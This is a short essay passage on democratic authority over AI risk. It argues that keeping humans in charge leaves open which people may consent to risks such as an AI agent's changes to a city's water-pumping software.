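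Both sides say that people should govern, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, but neither specifies which people. A company can keep a human in charge of every decision and still impose risks on a city that never gave that human any authority. Torres (2026) had complained in September, in the *Truthdig* article *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, that AI companies were deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Nobody could collect that consent from each person, but the complaint still holds if it is about whether the companies had the authority to impose those risks. A council can consent on behalf of a city to a risk to its water, but no single government can consent on behalf of everyone if a training run endangers people everywhere.

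Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but his examples differ in who bears the risk. Patients can refuse a cancer drug, but lawmakers have to decide whether self-driving cars may use the road, because pedestrians cannot refuse the risk. Writing software may endanger nobody or a whole city, depending on what the software controls. The agent that rewrites the pumping software is only completing a task, but whoever approves the installation is governing on a small scale, because they are deciding how much risk 200,000 people will bear to save money.
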